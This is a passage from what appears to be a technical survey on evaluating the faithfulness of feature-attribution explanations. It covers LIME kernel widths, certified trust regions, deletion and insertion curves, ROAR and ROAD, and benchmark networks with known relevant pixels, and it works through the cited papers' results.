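Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the network often enough to answer it. Their experiment used 20 such runs to establish the true answer, so no attribution could have been more accurate than querying the network directly.

The number of runs needed depends on what the user knows about the network. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any effect that reaches size ε within the radius r. Testing evenly spaced values less than 2ε/L apart will reveal any such effect, because at least one tested value lies within ε/L of the point where the effect reaches ε. This takes slightly more than rL/ε runs. With r = 0.1, L = 5 and ε = 0.05, that is about 10.

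Without a limit on L, the user can sample values at random and accept a small risk of error. Suppose the output is a probability, and its averages above and below the current value differ by Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, n random values on each side put the two averages in the wrong order with probability at most e^(−nΔ²). Keeping that probability below 5 percent takes about 3/Δ² values per side, which is 300 for a gap of 0.1 and 30,000 for a gap of 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues derive their own formula for the number of queries, and one of their examples needs roughly 20,000. These are worst-case figures, and for a smooth function a few dozen evenly spaced values are usually enough. The user can check whether the answer has settled by doubling the number of values.

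Direct querying takes little compute for a few features but a lot for a whole heatmap. At 20 runs per feature, a credit model with 20 features needs 400 runs, while a 224 × 224 colour photograph needs about 3 million. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass in either case. A reasonable compromise is to use an attribution to pick 50 features or patches and check those with 1,000 runs. This will reveal wrong signs among the chosen features but not important features that the attribution ranked low, so the tester should also check a random sample of the low-ranked ones.

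Moving one feature at a time also misses interactions. At (0, 0), the output of x₁x₂ changes only if both features move. Testing every pair of features in the 20-feature credit model on a 20 × 20 grid would take 76,000 runs, so the user needs some idea of which features might interact.

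## Finding the radius within which an explanation holds

A fidelity curve shows the error at each radius, but people using an explanation often know how much error they can tolerate and need to find how far from x the scores stay within that limit. Consider the function with the kink, 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂, at (1, 1), where x₁ can move in either direction and the tolerated error is 0.2. The gradient holds up to a radius of 0.55, just past the kink. Integrated Gradients is off by 2 per unit of movement close to the input, so it holds only up to a radius of 0.1.

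Most research on this question concerns local surrogates such as LIME, which predict the model's output rather than the change in it. A surrogate can therefore be wrong even at x, the input being explained. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) reports experiments in which LIME systematically failed to reproduce the model's output at x. A test of predicted changes can't reveal this error, because the predicted and actual changes are both zero at x.

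### Fidelity in a sphere around the input

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called Local Fidelity. The tester draws points uniformly from a sphere around x and measures how well the surrogate's predicted classes agree with the model's. The surrogate stays fixed while the sphere grows. The radius is a percentage of the distance from x to the farthest point in the dataset.

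They tried this on a random forest trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. For the three predictions they examined, LIME agreed with the forest significantly less in small spheres than in large ones. LIME had captured the overall shape of the forest's boundary but not its local shape, since LIME's three straight boundaries had similar slopes although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points.

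The cause is how LIME samples tabular data. It draws points from a distribution that matches the whole dataset, regardless of where x is, then gives more weight to the points near x. The kernel width, 0.75√d by default for d features, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

That default is very wide. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the standard implementation, which divides each feature's range into four bins and picks a bin at random for each feature of a new sample. The surrogate sees only whether each feature is in the same bin as x. On average, three quarters of the features land in a different bin, and the weight of such a sample is

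exp(−0.75d / (2 × 0.5625d)) ≈ 0.51

In a credit model with 20 features, a sample that differs from the applicant on 15 of them still gets half the weight of the applicant's own record. Binning the features also puts a lower limit on the useful radius, because the surrogate predicts no change when a perturbation keeps every feature in its bin.

Laugel and colleagues compared LIME with two alternatives. LIME-K is LIME with a narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset. Local Surrogate, their own method, searches for the nearest point that the model puts in a different class and samples uniformly around that point. The table gives average Local Fidelity in small spheres. (The paper's text puts the radius at 20 percent and the table's caption at 5 percent.)

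| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel helped much less than moving the samples. But Local Fidelity compares predicted classes, which favours surrogates fitted at the class boundary, so a good score is weak evidence about the slopes at x. The score is also uninformative for a sphere that doesn't reach the boundary, because all the points in the sphere belong to one class and any surrogate that always predicts that class agrees perfectly with the network.

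Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, refitted the surrogate at every radius. They explained a neural network trained on the same kind of crescents with a logistic regression fitted to 2,000 points drawn uniformly from each sphere. As the sphere shrank, the surrogate's accuracy rose and then levelled off. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest sphere and negative in the smaller ones. The sign change persisted when they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh draw of 200 points.

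These results don't contradict those of Laugel and colleagues. Refitting the surrogate at each radius measures how good a simple explanation could be there, while testing a fixed surrogate measures how far from the input one explanation can be trusted.

### When the kernel is too narrow

LIME breaks down if its kernel becomes too narrow. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's classification of a wine and found that every coefficient was zero at a kernel width of 0.1. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines they plotted, LIME's surrogate never explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the forest's output, and the fit didn't improve steadily as the kernel widened.

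The zeros arise because LIME generates its samples without regard to the kernel width. When the kernel is very narrow, almost all the weight falls on x itself, and slopes can't be estimated from a single point. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculate the weights for a picture cut into 20 segments, using the default kernel width for images of 0.25. Removing one segment reduces a sample's weight to about 10⁻⁷, and removing half of them reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one random sample in 50,000 keeps at least 19 segments. With so little weight on the data, the penalty in LIME's regression dominates and pulls the coefficients towards zero.

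The rest is mostly noise. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on the same image with 16,384 samples each time, changing only the random seed. The two explanations overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both groups solve this by drawing samples at the intended distance. Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME fades image segments partly towards black instead of removing them, and adds Gaussian noise to tabular data. As the width approaches zero, its coefficients approach the gradient. The gradient is uninformative for a random forest, whose output is piecewise constant and has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger width there. s-LIME also can't be applied to text, because a word can't be partly removed.

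Tan and colleagues' closest equivalent to LIME keeps each segment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. It converges to the same explanation as LIME with far fewer samples. But at σ = 0.25, it would change a picture of 20 segments in only about two draws in a million. Because the smallest possible change is the removal of a whole segment, no kernel can make the explanation more local than that.

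Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how the error varies with kernel width. They compared LIME with LEMON, which fits a linear surrogate to points drawn directly from a ball around x, and with their own HF-LIME, which samples the same way but fits a nonlinear surrogate. They refitted each method at every width and tested it on 50,000 new points at that width. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicted probability for a random forest trained on diabetes data.

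| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.064 | 0.036 |
| 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.054 |
| 2.25 (LIME's default) | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| 4.0 | 0.419 | 0.096 | 0.060 |

LEMON differs from LIME mainly in how it samples, and its error was less than half of LIME's at the default width. Using a nonlinear surrogate reduced the error further, but such a surrogate doesn't give each feature a single score that applies whether the feature increases or decreases.

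Choosing a kernel width remains difficult. On German credit data, *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that slight changes in the width could change LIME's coefficients considerably, and noted that there are no known true importances to guide the choice. *Green LIME* (2025) computes a separate width for each input by running LIME repeatedly, which it describes as inefficient. The width, like the neighbourhood for a test, is best chosen to suit the explanation's intended use.

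### Target-Model Skill

An error is hard to judge without a baseline. In Shrestha and colleagues' test on wine data with a naive Bayes classifier, LIME's error reached 0.848 at a width of 4, whereas a surrogate that always output 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds this comparison into the score. If D(g) is the mean squared difference between the surrogate g and the model over a chosen set of test points, and D(r) is the same quantity for a simple reference predictor r, then

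Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g) / D(r)

A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the model, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. If the reference always predicts f(x) and the surrogate is exact at x, the skill is 1 minus the normalised error.

Burger trained a small neural network on points forming two crescents and picked 50 inputs that the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 points drawn with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, then tested it on 4,500 new points from the same distribution. The reference predictor always predicted the network's average probability over the fitting points.

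| Distance from the input | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 mostly describes points far from the input. The error is twice the overall figure at the points closest to the input, and the skill there is only 0.26. The surrogate was off by 0.19 on average at the inputs themselves, where the network's probability was about 0.5. The overall score is correct for the points it covers, as Burger notes, but misleading for anyone interested in the immediate surroundings of x.

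This is a hard case for a surrogate because all 50 inputs lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output tends to change quickly, and the noise was about as wide as the data. A surrogate fitted to narrower noise would probably do better near the input. But the imbalance in the test points gets much worse with more features. With 20 features and the same noise, a fraction of only about 10⁻²⁰ of the points would fall within 0.3 of the input, so the tester would have to sample that region separately.

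Burger also found that equally accurate explanations can rank features differently. For 250 census records, Burger fitted LIME's surrogate to nearby real records, then repeated the fit after shuffling feature values among those records. The mean squared error on other real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but shuffling changed the top-ranked feature in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Even if an explanation holds within some radius, another with a different ranking may therefore hold there too.

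For models with only binary features, Koriche and colleagues bound how misleading an explanation's average error can be. Their bound applies to explanations that use at most k features and are exact at x. Among inputs for which such an explanation predicts the same output as at x, the mean squared change in the model's output is at most the explanation's overall mean squared error divided by the probability that a random perturbation leaves all k features unchanged. With five features that each keep their value 95 percent of the time, the bound is 1.3 times the overall error. If each feature is equally likely to flip or stay, the bound is 32 times the overall error, so a low average error guarantees very little.

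### Certifying a trust region

Average fidelity can be high even when an explanation fails at a few points, so Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for a region where it holds at every point. They define fidelity at a point as 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's output and the explanation's prediction. Their usual threshold of 0.75 therefore allows an error of up to 0.25. The trust region is the largest box centred on x in which every point meets the threshold. Each feature can change by at most the box's half-width w, so the box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius w.

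The method needs only the model's outputs, and searches for w as follows:

1. Choose a first box and sample points inside it, running the model on each.
2. If every point meets the threshold, certify the box and double its half-width. From then on, sample only between the certified box and the larger one.
3. If a point fails, look at how far each of its features has moved from x. Take the smallest of these distances that exceeds the certified half-width as an upper limit, and try a box halfway between the certified half-width and that limit.
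4. Stop after a fixed number of boxes, ten in the experiments, and return the largest certified one.

There are three ways to sample. Uniform sampling spreads points at random. Incremental sampling picks random centres and samples a cluster around each, using more centres and smaller clusters in each round. Adaptive sampling repeatedly drops the half of the centres with the higher fidelity and samples more densely around the rest, where a failure is more likely. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend uniform sampling for up to about 100 features, incremental sampling for about 1,000 and adaptive sampling for about 10,000.

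Each box can use up to Q runs of the model. At the largest budget tested, Q = 10,000, ten boxes can take 100,000 runs. On an artificial function with 10,000 features, the whole search took 5 seconds with uniform sampling and 88 seconds with adaptive sampling. An adapted general-purpose optimiser took 73 minutes to reach a similar answer.

Near x = 0, the artificial function is the sum of the features, and the explanation gives each feature a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. The error is largest at two opposite corners of the box, where it equals 0.25·d·w. It reaches the tolerance of 0.25 when w = 1/d, so the true trust region has a half-width of 1/d. The table gives the average half-widths found with Q = 10,000.

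| Features | True half-width | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 | 0.000091 | 0.000094 |

This close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because random points almost never fall near the corners of the box. With 100 features and a box twice the true width, the error at a random point is typically about 0.03, and a failure would require a draw nearly nine standard deviations from the average. A test using ten thousand uniform draws would almost certainly find no failure, so a box twice too wide would pass.

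The accuracy may come from step 3 instead. If 100 features each move by a random amount of up to 1, the smallest movement averages about 0.01. A search that found a failure at its initial half-width of 1 would then settle near 0.01, even if its later samples revealed nothing. Dhurandhar and colleagues' comparison supports this reading, because the search overestimated the true width in high dimensions when they set the upper limit from the largest or the average movement. A better check would use functions whose true half-width isn't 1/d.

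### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the chance of missing a failure. If the explanation fails by more than a small margin in a share s of the region, the chance that Q uniformly sampled points all miss that share is at most e^(−Qs). For Q = 10,000 and s = 0.001, this limit is about 0.00005. With the same Q and s = 0.000001, it is about 0.99, so the guarantee is very weak.

Because s is not known in advance, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the distribution of fidelities from the sampled points, but this estimate misses any small pocket of failures that no sample hit. They also offer a second bound, from extreme value theory, based on the gap between the two lowest fidelities observed. For the function with 10,000 features, uniform sampling and Q = 10,000, their first bound on the probability of a near-correct answer is 1.000 and the second is 0.07. The first bound is also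 1.000 for the incremental strategy with ten features, which returned an average half-width of 0.117. In a box of that size, the largest error is 0.29, which exceeds the tolerance by more than the bound's margin of 0.01.

A certified region is thus one in which a search found no failure. The only unconditional guarantee in the paper requires a known limit L on how fast the model's output can change. If the explanation is exact at x and its slope vector has length ‖φ‖, its error stays within a tolerance t up to a Euclidean distance of

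t / (‖φ‖ + L)

For the artificial function, this distance certifies a box with a half-width of 0.14/d without any sampling, about a seventh of the true one.

### Trust regions on real data

Dhurandhar and colleagues also certified LIME and SHAP explanations for two image networks and for tree-based models of credit and heart data. LIME's regions were typically much larger than SHAP's, but that doesn't make LIME the better explanation, because SHAP usually matched the model exactly at x and LIME often didn't. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at x but stayed above the threshold over a wider region than SHAP's. For another, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 at x, so it had no trust region, although SHAP did.

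A region can also be wide simply because the model's output barely changes near x. A useful baseline is the trust region of an "explanation" that predicts no change. If an explanation's region is no wider than this baseline, its scores add nothing at that tolerance. For the artificial function, the baseline region has a half-width of 1/(4d), and the slopes of 0.75 make the region four times as wide.

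One proposed use of a trust region is to apply one case's explanation to everyone inside it. On the credit data, this took 80 percent fewer model runs than explaining each applicant separately with LIME. But Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as inside the region if the 60 percent of features that LIME ranked highest were within the box, even if the rest were not. When they required 80 percent, the regions covered almost no other applicants. Most reused explanations still met the fidelity threshold, but the reduction in model runs comes from applying them outside the boxes that the search certified.

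### A certified radius and a fidelity curve

A certified radius is useful to someone who needs a single limit, such as a lender deciding how large a change in an applicant's record an explanation can cover. However, the radius can be very small because the explanation fails at a single unrealistic input. A fidelity curve is more useful for comparing methods because it shows the typical error at each distance and how quickly it grows, though it can look good even when the explanation fails badly for a few perturbations.

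The certified radius covers perturbations that move all the features at once. For the artificial function with 100 features, the radius is 0.01, but a single feature can move 100 times as far on its own before the error reaches 0.25. Someone interested in one feature should therefore test that feature separately.

Measuring the error at only one radius is most misleading when the error rises and then falls as the radius grows. For the function with the kink, Integrated Gradients has the following errors as x₁ decreases from 1.

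| Step down in x₁ | Actual change | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | −2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −2.0 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the certified radius is 0.1, because the box has to exclude the failures beyond that point. But the explanation is accurate again for steps between 0.9 and 1.1, which include the full step to the baseline. A user who cares about that step would be wrong to reject the explanation because of its small radius.

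Average errors create the opposite risk, because the radius at which they meet a tolerance can depend on whether the tester searches outward or inward. In the diabetes results, LIME meets a tolerance of 0.11 at kernel widths of 0.1 and 1.0 but not at 0.3 or 0.5. A tester who widened the kernel until LIME first failed would report 0.1, while one who narrowed it from 4.0 until LIME first passed would report 1.0. To avoid this, the tester can divide the space around x into shells and plot the average and largest errors found in each, which would show both a failure close to the input and a recovery farther out.

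## Large perturbations and inputs unlike the training data

At the largest radii, the tester replaces features outright, for example by blacking out pixels or deleting words. The network's output is as easy to measure as at smaller radii, but the result is harder to interpret because a photograph with many blacked-out pixels is off-distribution, unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Deletion and insertion curves

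The two best-known tests of this kind, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (2018), which also introduced an attribution method of that name. In deletion, the tester removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the probability of the explained class after each step. The probability should drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In insertion, the tester starts from a blurred or black image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should rise early, so a larger area is better.

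Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. For the function with the kink, 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂, the gradient and Integrated Gradients both rank x₁ first at (1, 1). They therefore get the same deletion curve, with the output falling from 3 to 1 to 0, although only Integrated Gradients predicts the first fall correctly.

A deletion curve covers every radius up to the distance from the input to the baseline, but its steps are concentrated at large radii. On a mid-grey photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, turning 1 percent of the pixels black gives a perturbation of length 19, 10 percent gives 61, half gives 137 and the whole image gives 194. Half of the steps therefore lie beyond 137. Even the first step of a hundred-step curve is a root-mean-square change of about 13 grey levels, roughly 85 times the departure scale of ResNet-50's embedding in random directions.

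Insertion covers the same radii in the opposite direction. If it starts from black, the image is still 184 away from the original after the tester has restored the top 10 percent of the pixels. A good ranking therefore stands out much closer to the input in deletion than in insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason. Its own attribution method also does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion, but the argument from distance holds regardless.

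### When the altered image is the problem

Removing pixels can lower a network's output because the network was using them, or because the altered image is too unusual for it to process properly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the alteration alone can reduce accuracy. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the useful information was still there.

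*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* reports that deleting or blurring random pixels was enough to change the predictions of a ResNet and a vision transformer, although most of the content remained visible. When the researchers altered the pixels that attribution maps ranked highest, the networks classified some of the photographs as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain". The "jigsaw puzzle" label may be a response to the missing pieces, but a deletion test would still count the steep fall in the original class's probability as a success for the map.

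The fall is still part of the network's actual behaviour, and a faithful attribution should predict it. But it is a mistake to take the fall as evidence that the network had been relying on what those pixels showed.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, low accuracy suggests that the map found the informative pixels.

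On three image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad also did worse than the random ranking, but two variants did far better. One squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and the other takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

ROAR needs a great deal of computing. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. Because of the computing required, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

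A more serious problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the maps explain the original network, not the retrained ones. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. For example, if two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that pixel changes the original network's output, but a retrained network can use the other.

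Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has the same weakness. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. When they removed the twelve uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until they began removing the informative ones. The early fall is the correct result for a test of the original model, because that model depended on the uninformative features. All 16 features share a large noise term, and a least-squares model uses the uninformative ones to cancel it. Hooker and colleagues instead regard the early fall as a failure of testing without retraining.

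ROAR scores also depend heavily on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from bird photographs, neither of which uses information about the network.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
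| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A random rectangle scores very well as an explanation on this measure, because removing a solid block also removes the neighbouring pixels that would show much the same thing. Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It could also make a map more accurate by averaging out noise, so the random rectangles are stronger evidence that the measure is biased towards compact regions.

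Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. In their example, the label equals the first of two random bits. A map that always ranks the first bit highest gets the best possible score, even for a network that ignores that bit.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another side effect of retraining, called class information leakage. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the grey patch that replaces the object is on the same side. The retrained network can predict the class from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

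To measure how much class information leaks through the masks, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show only where pixels are missing. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

An alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills in the removed pixels so that the removal is hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus some noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and diagonal neighbours 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the tester solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

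Rong and colleagues checked whether varying the test changed the ranking of eight attribution methods. They removed either the most or the least important pixels first, with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Comparison | Fixed colour | ROAD filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
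| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD leaves out retraining because it made so little difference with the new filling. This cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33, and the test is again run on the original network. The gain in consistency without retraining probably has little to do with the leak, because a fixed network can't learn what the masks mean. More likely, the gain comes from the smoother filling, which produces less unusual images.

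However, two tests can agree and both be wrong. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so filling in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours restores most of the information the tester removed. A map that correctly highlights scattered pixels will therefore score poorly. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. Large gaps have the opposite problem, because filling them produces a smooth smear unlike anything in a real photograph.

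ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD results for three ImageNet classifiers, with standard deviations of at most 0.003 over three random seeds. These deviations reflect the noise in the filling and the order of removal, but not how the results would change with a different filling method.

### Generated replacements

An image generator can fill removed regions with realistic content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the highest-ranked patches, prompting it with the name of the classifier's second most likely class. The attribution map succeeds if the prediction switches to that class, so an accidental switch to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count.

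On all three convolutional networks, the repainting separated real attribution methods from random rankings better than the usual fillings did. On VGG, the average separation was 0.55 with the repainting, 0.42 with blur, 0.18 with deletion and 0.10 with the mean colour, on a scale where the attribution methods' scores span 0 to 1.

The method is slow and works only for classes that the generator can draw reliably. For ResNet-50, these were 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method also repaints whole 16 × 16 patches, because the generator handles isolated pixels badly.

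The test also measures something different from removal, because painting a second animal into a picture adds evidence for another class. The prediction may switch even if the network barely used the original patch. The score is also partly circular. To confirm that the repainting caused the switch, the test compares attribution maps from before and after, and it makes those maps with the method being evaluated. In a user study, 22 participants overwhelmingly preferred the maps that the new test ranked highest, but this preference only shows that people find the maps plausible and doesn't establish that they are faithful to the network.

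### How much the replacement value matters

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested four ways of removing patches from the input of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The first two replaced the patches with "black" or "white", which were values ten standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no replacement value because it stops the transformer's attention layers from using the removed patches.

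The table gives areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from all layers.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
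| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method beats the random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does worse than random. The best methods lead the random ranking by 0.176, and HiResCAM by 0.095, when attention masking is used instead. The gap is probably small with black patches because a few of them anywhere in the scan are enough to disable the classifier. The areas with black patches are close to one third, which is the average confidence expected from a three-class network that gets no usable information from its input.

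Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the top-ranked method switches between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap under every replacement. How far a method scores from random matters more, because it determines whether a reader concludes that the method works at all.

Another design choice, averaging maps over all three classes, had an equally large effect. Poolpol and colleagues did this to compare the other methods with attention maps that don't depend on the class. Under attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the random ranking's 0.512. The classifier was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, which limits how far these numbers generalise. But a map should describe what the network does even when the network is wrong, so low accuracy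 doesn't justify an unfaithful map.

The replacement value can also favour methods whose baseline is close to it. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, but a test that replaces pixels with the mean colour changes black pixels too. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) used mean-colour replacement on three datasets and two networks. Integrated Gradients had an average deletion area (lower is better) of 0.264 with a black baseline, 0.127 with one random-noise baseline and 0.090 with 16 random-noise baselines. The noise is centred on mid-grey, which is closer to the mean colour than black is. Part of the improvement may come from this similarity, and repeating the test with black as the replacement value would show how much.

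### A network whose relevant pixels are known

For ordinary networks, nobody can check whether the attribution method that scores best on a deletion test is actually the most accurate. *AttributionLab* makes this check possible by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of several known colours and outputs the most common colour, so the coloured patches are the relevant features and the background is irrelevant.

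The researchers built two versions of the network. One ignores any colour it wasn't designed to recognise. In the other, unfamiliar colours activate extra channels with random connections, which distort the counts. This imitates the unpredictable behaviour of a trained network on strange inputs. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking of the attribution methods and the ranking based on the known relevant pixels.

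| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours upset the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When unfamiliar inputs disturbed the network's output, the insertion ranking was no better than chance. Deletion was less affected, which fits the argument that its decisive steps lie closer to the original image. Sensitivity-n, which compares the summed scores of random sets of pixels with the falls in output when those pixels are removed, did best in both versions. The experiment shows that the disturbance can change which method ranks first, but not how large the effect is in trained networks, because the designers chose how strongly unfamiliar colours disturb the network. Insertion reached only 0.42 even without the disturbance, so unfamiliar inputs are not its only problem.

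Attribution methods that rely on a baseline were just as sensitive. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed the faithfulness test when their baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey with red, green and blue values of 20. They failed when the baseline was pure black, which most people could hardly tell apart from that grey. Real photographs have no true background colour to use as a baseline.

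### Training a ranking on the test scores

If a good explanation is one with a small deletion area and a large insertion area, a method can optimise these areas directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to rank the pixels using the internal activations of the network it explains. At each training step, Ra-NEM keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, for a random k, and fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the ranking to raise the probability of the original class.

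Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four ImageNet networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Ra-NEM ranked first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher.

A method trained on a score should do well on it, so the averages are weak evidence that Ra-NEM explains networks better. The test used new images, but the fillings were zeros and blur, which were also used in training. When Møller and colleagues varied the filling on one network, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.20 with zeros, 0.16 with noise and 0.06 with blur. The order of the methods stayed the same, but most of the lead depended on the filling. Testing with a filling that Ra-NEM had not trained on would be more informative.

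A perfect score would also leave questions unanswered, because a single ranking can't always describe which features matter. The function max(0.6·x₁, x₂x₃) outputs 1 at (1, 1, 1). With a baseline of zeros, three rankings give the following outputs.

| Ranking | Output as features return | Output as features go |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
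| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 |

The best ranking is x₁, x₂, x₃ under insertion and x₂, x₁, x₃ under deletion. Neither ranking puts x₂ and x₃ in the top two places, although those two features alone produce the full output. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking identifies the best set of every size if each of those sets contains all the smaller ones. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models. They also note that Ra-NEM's scores only rank the features, so the scores don't predict any particular change in output.

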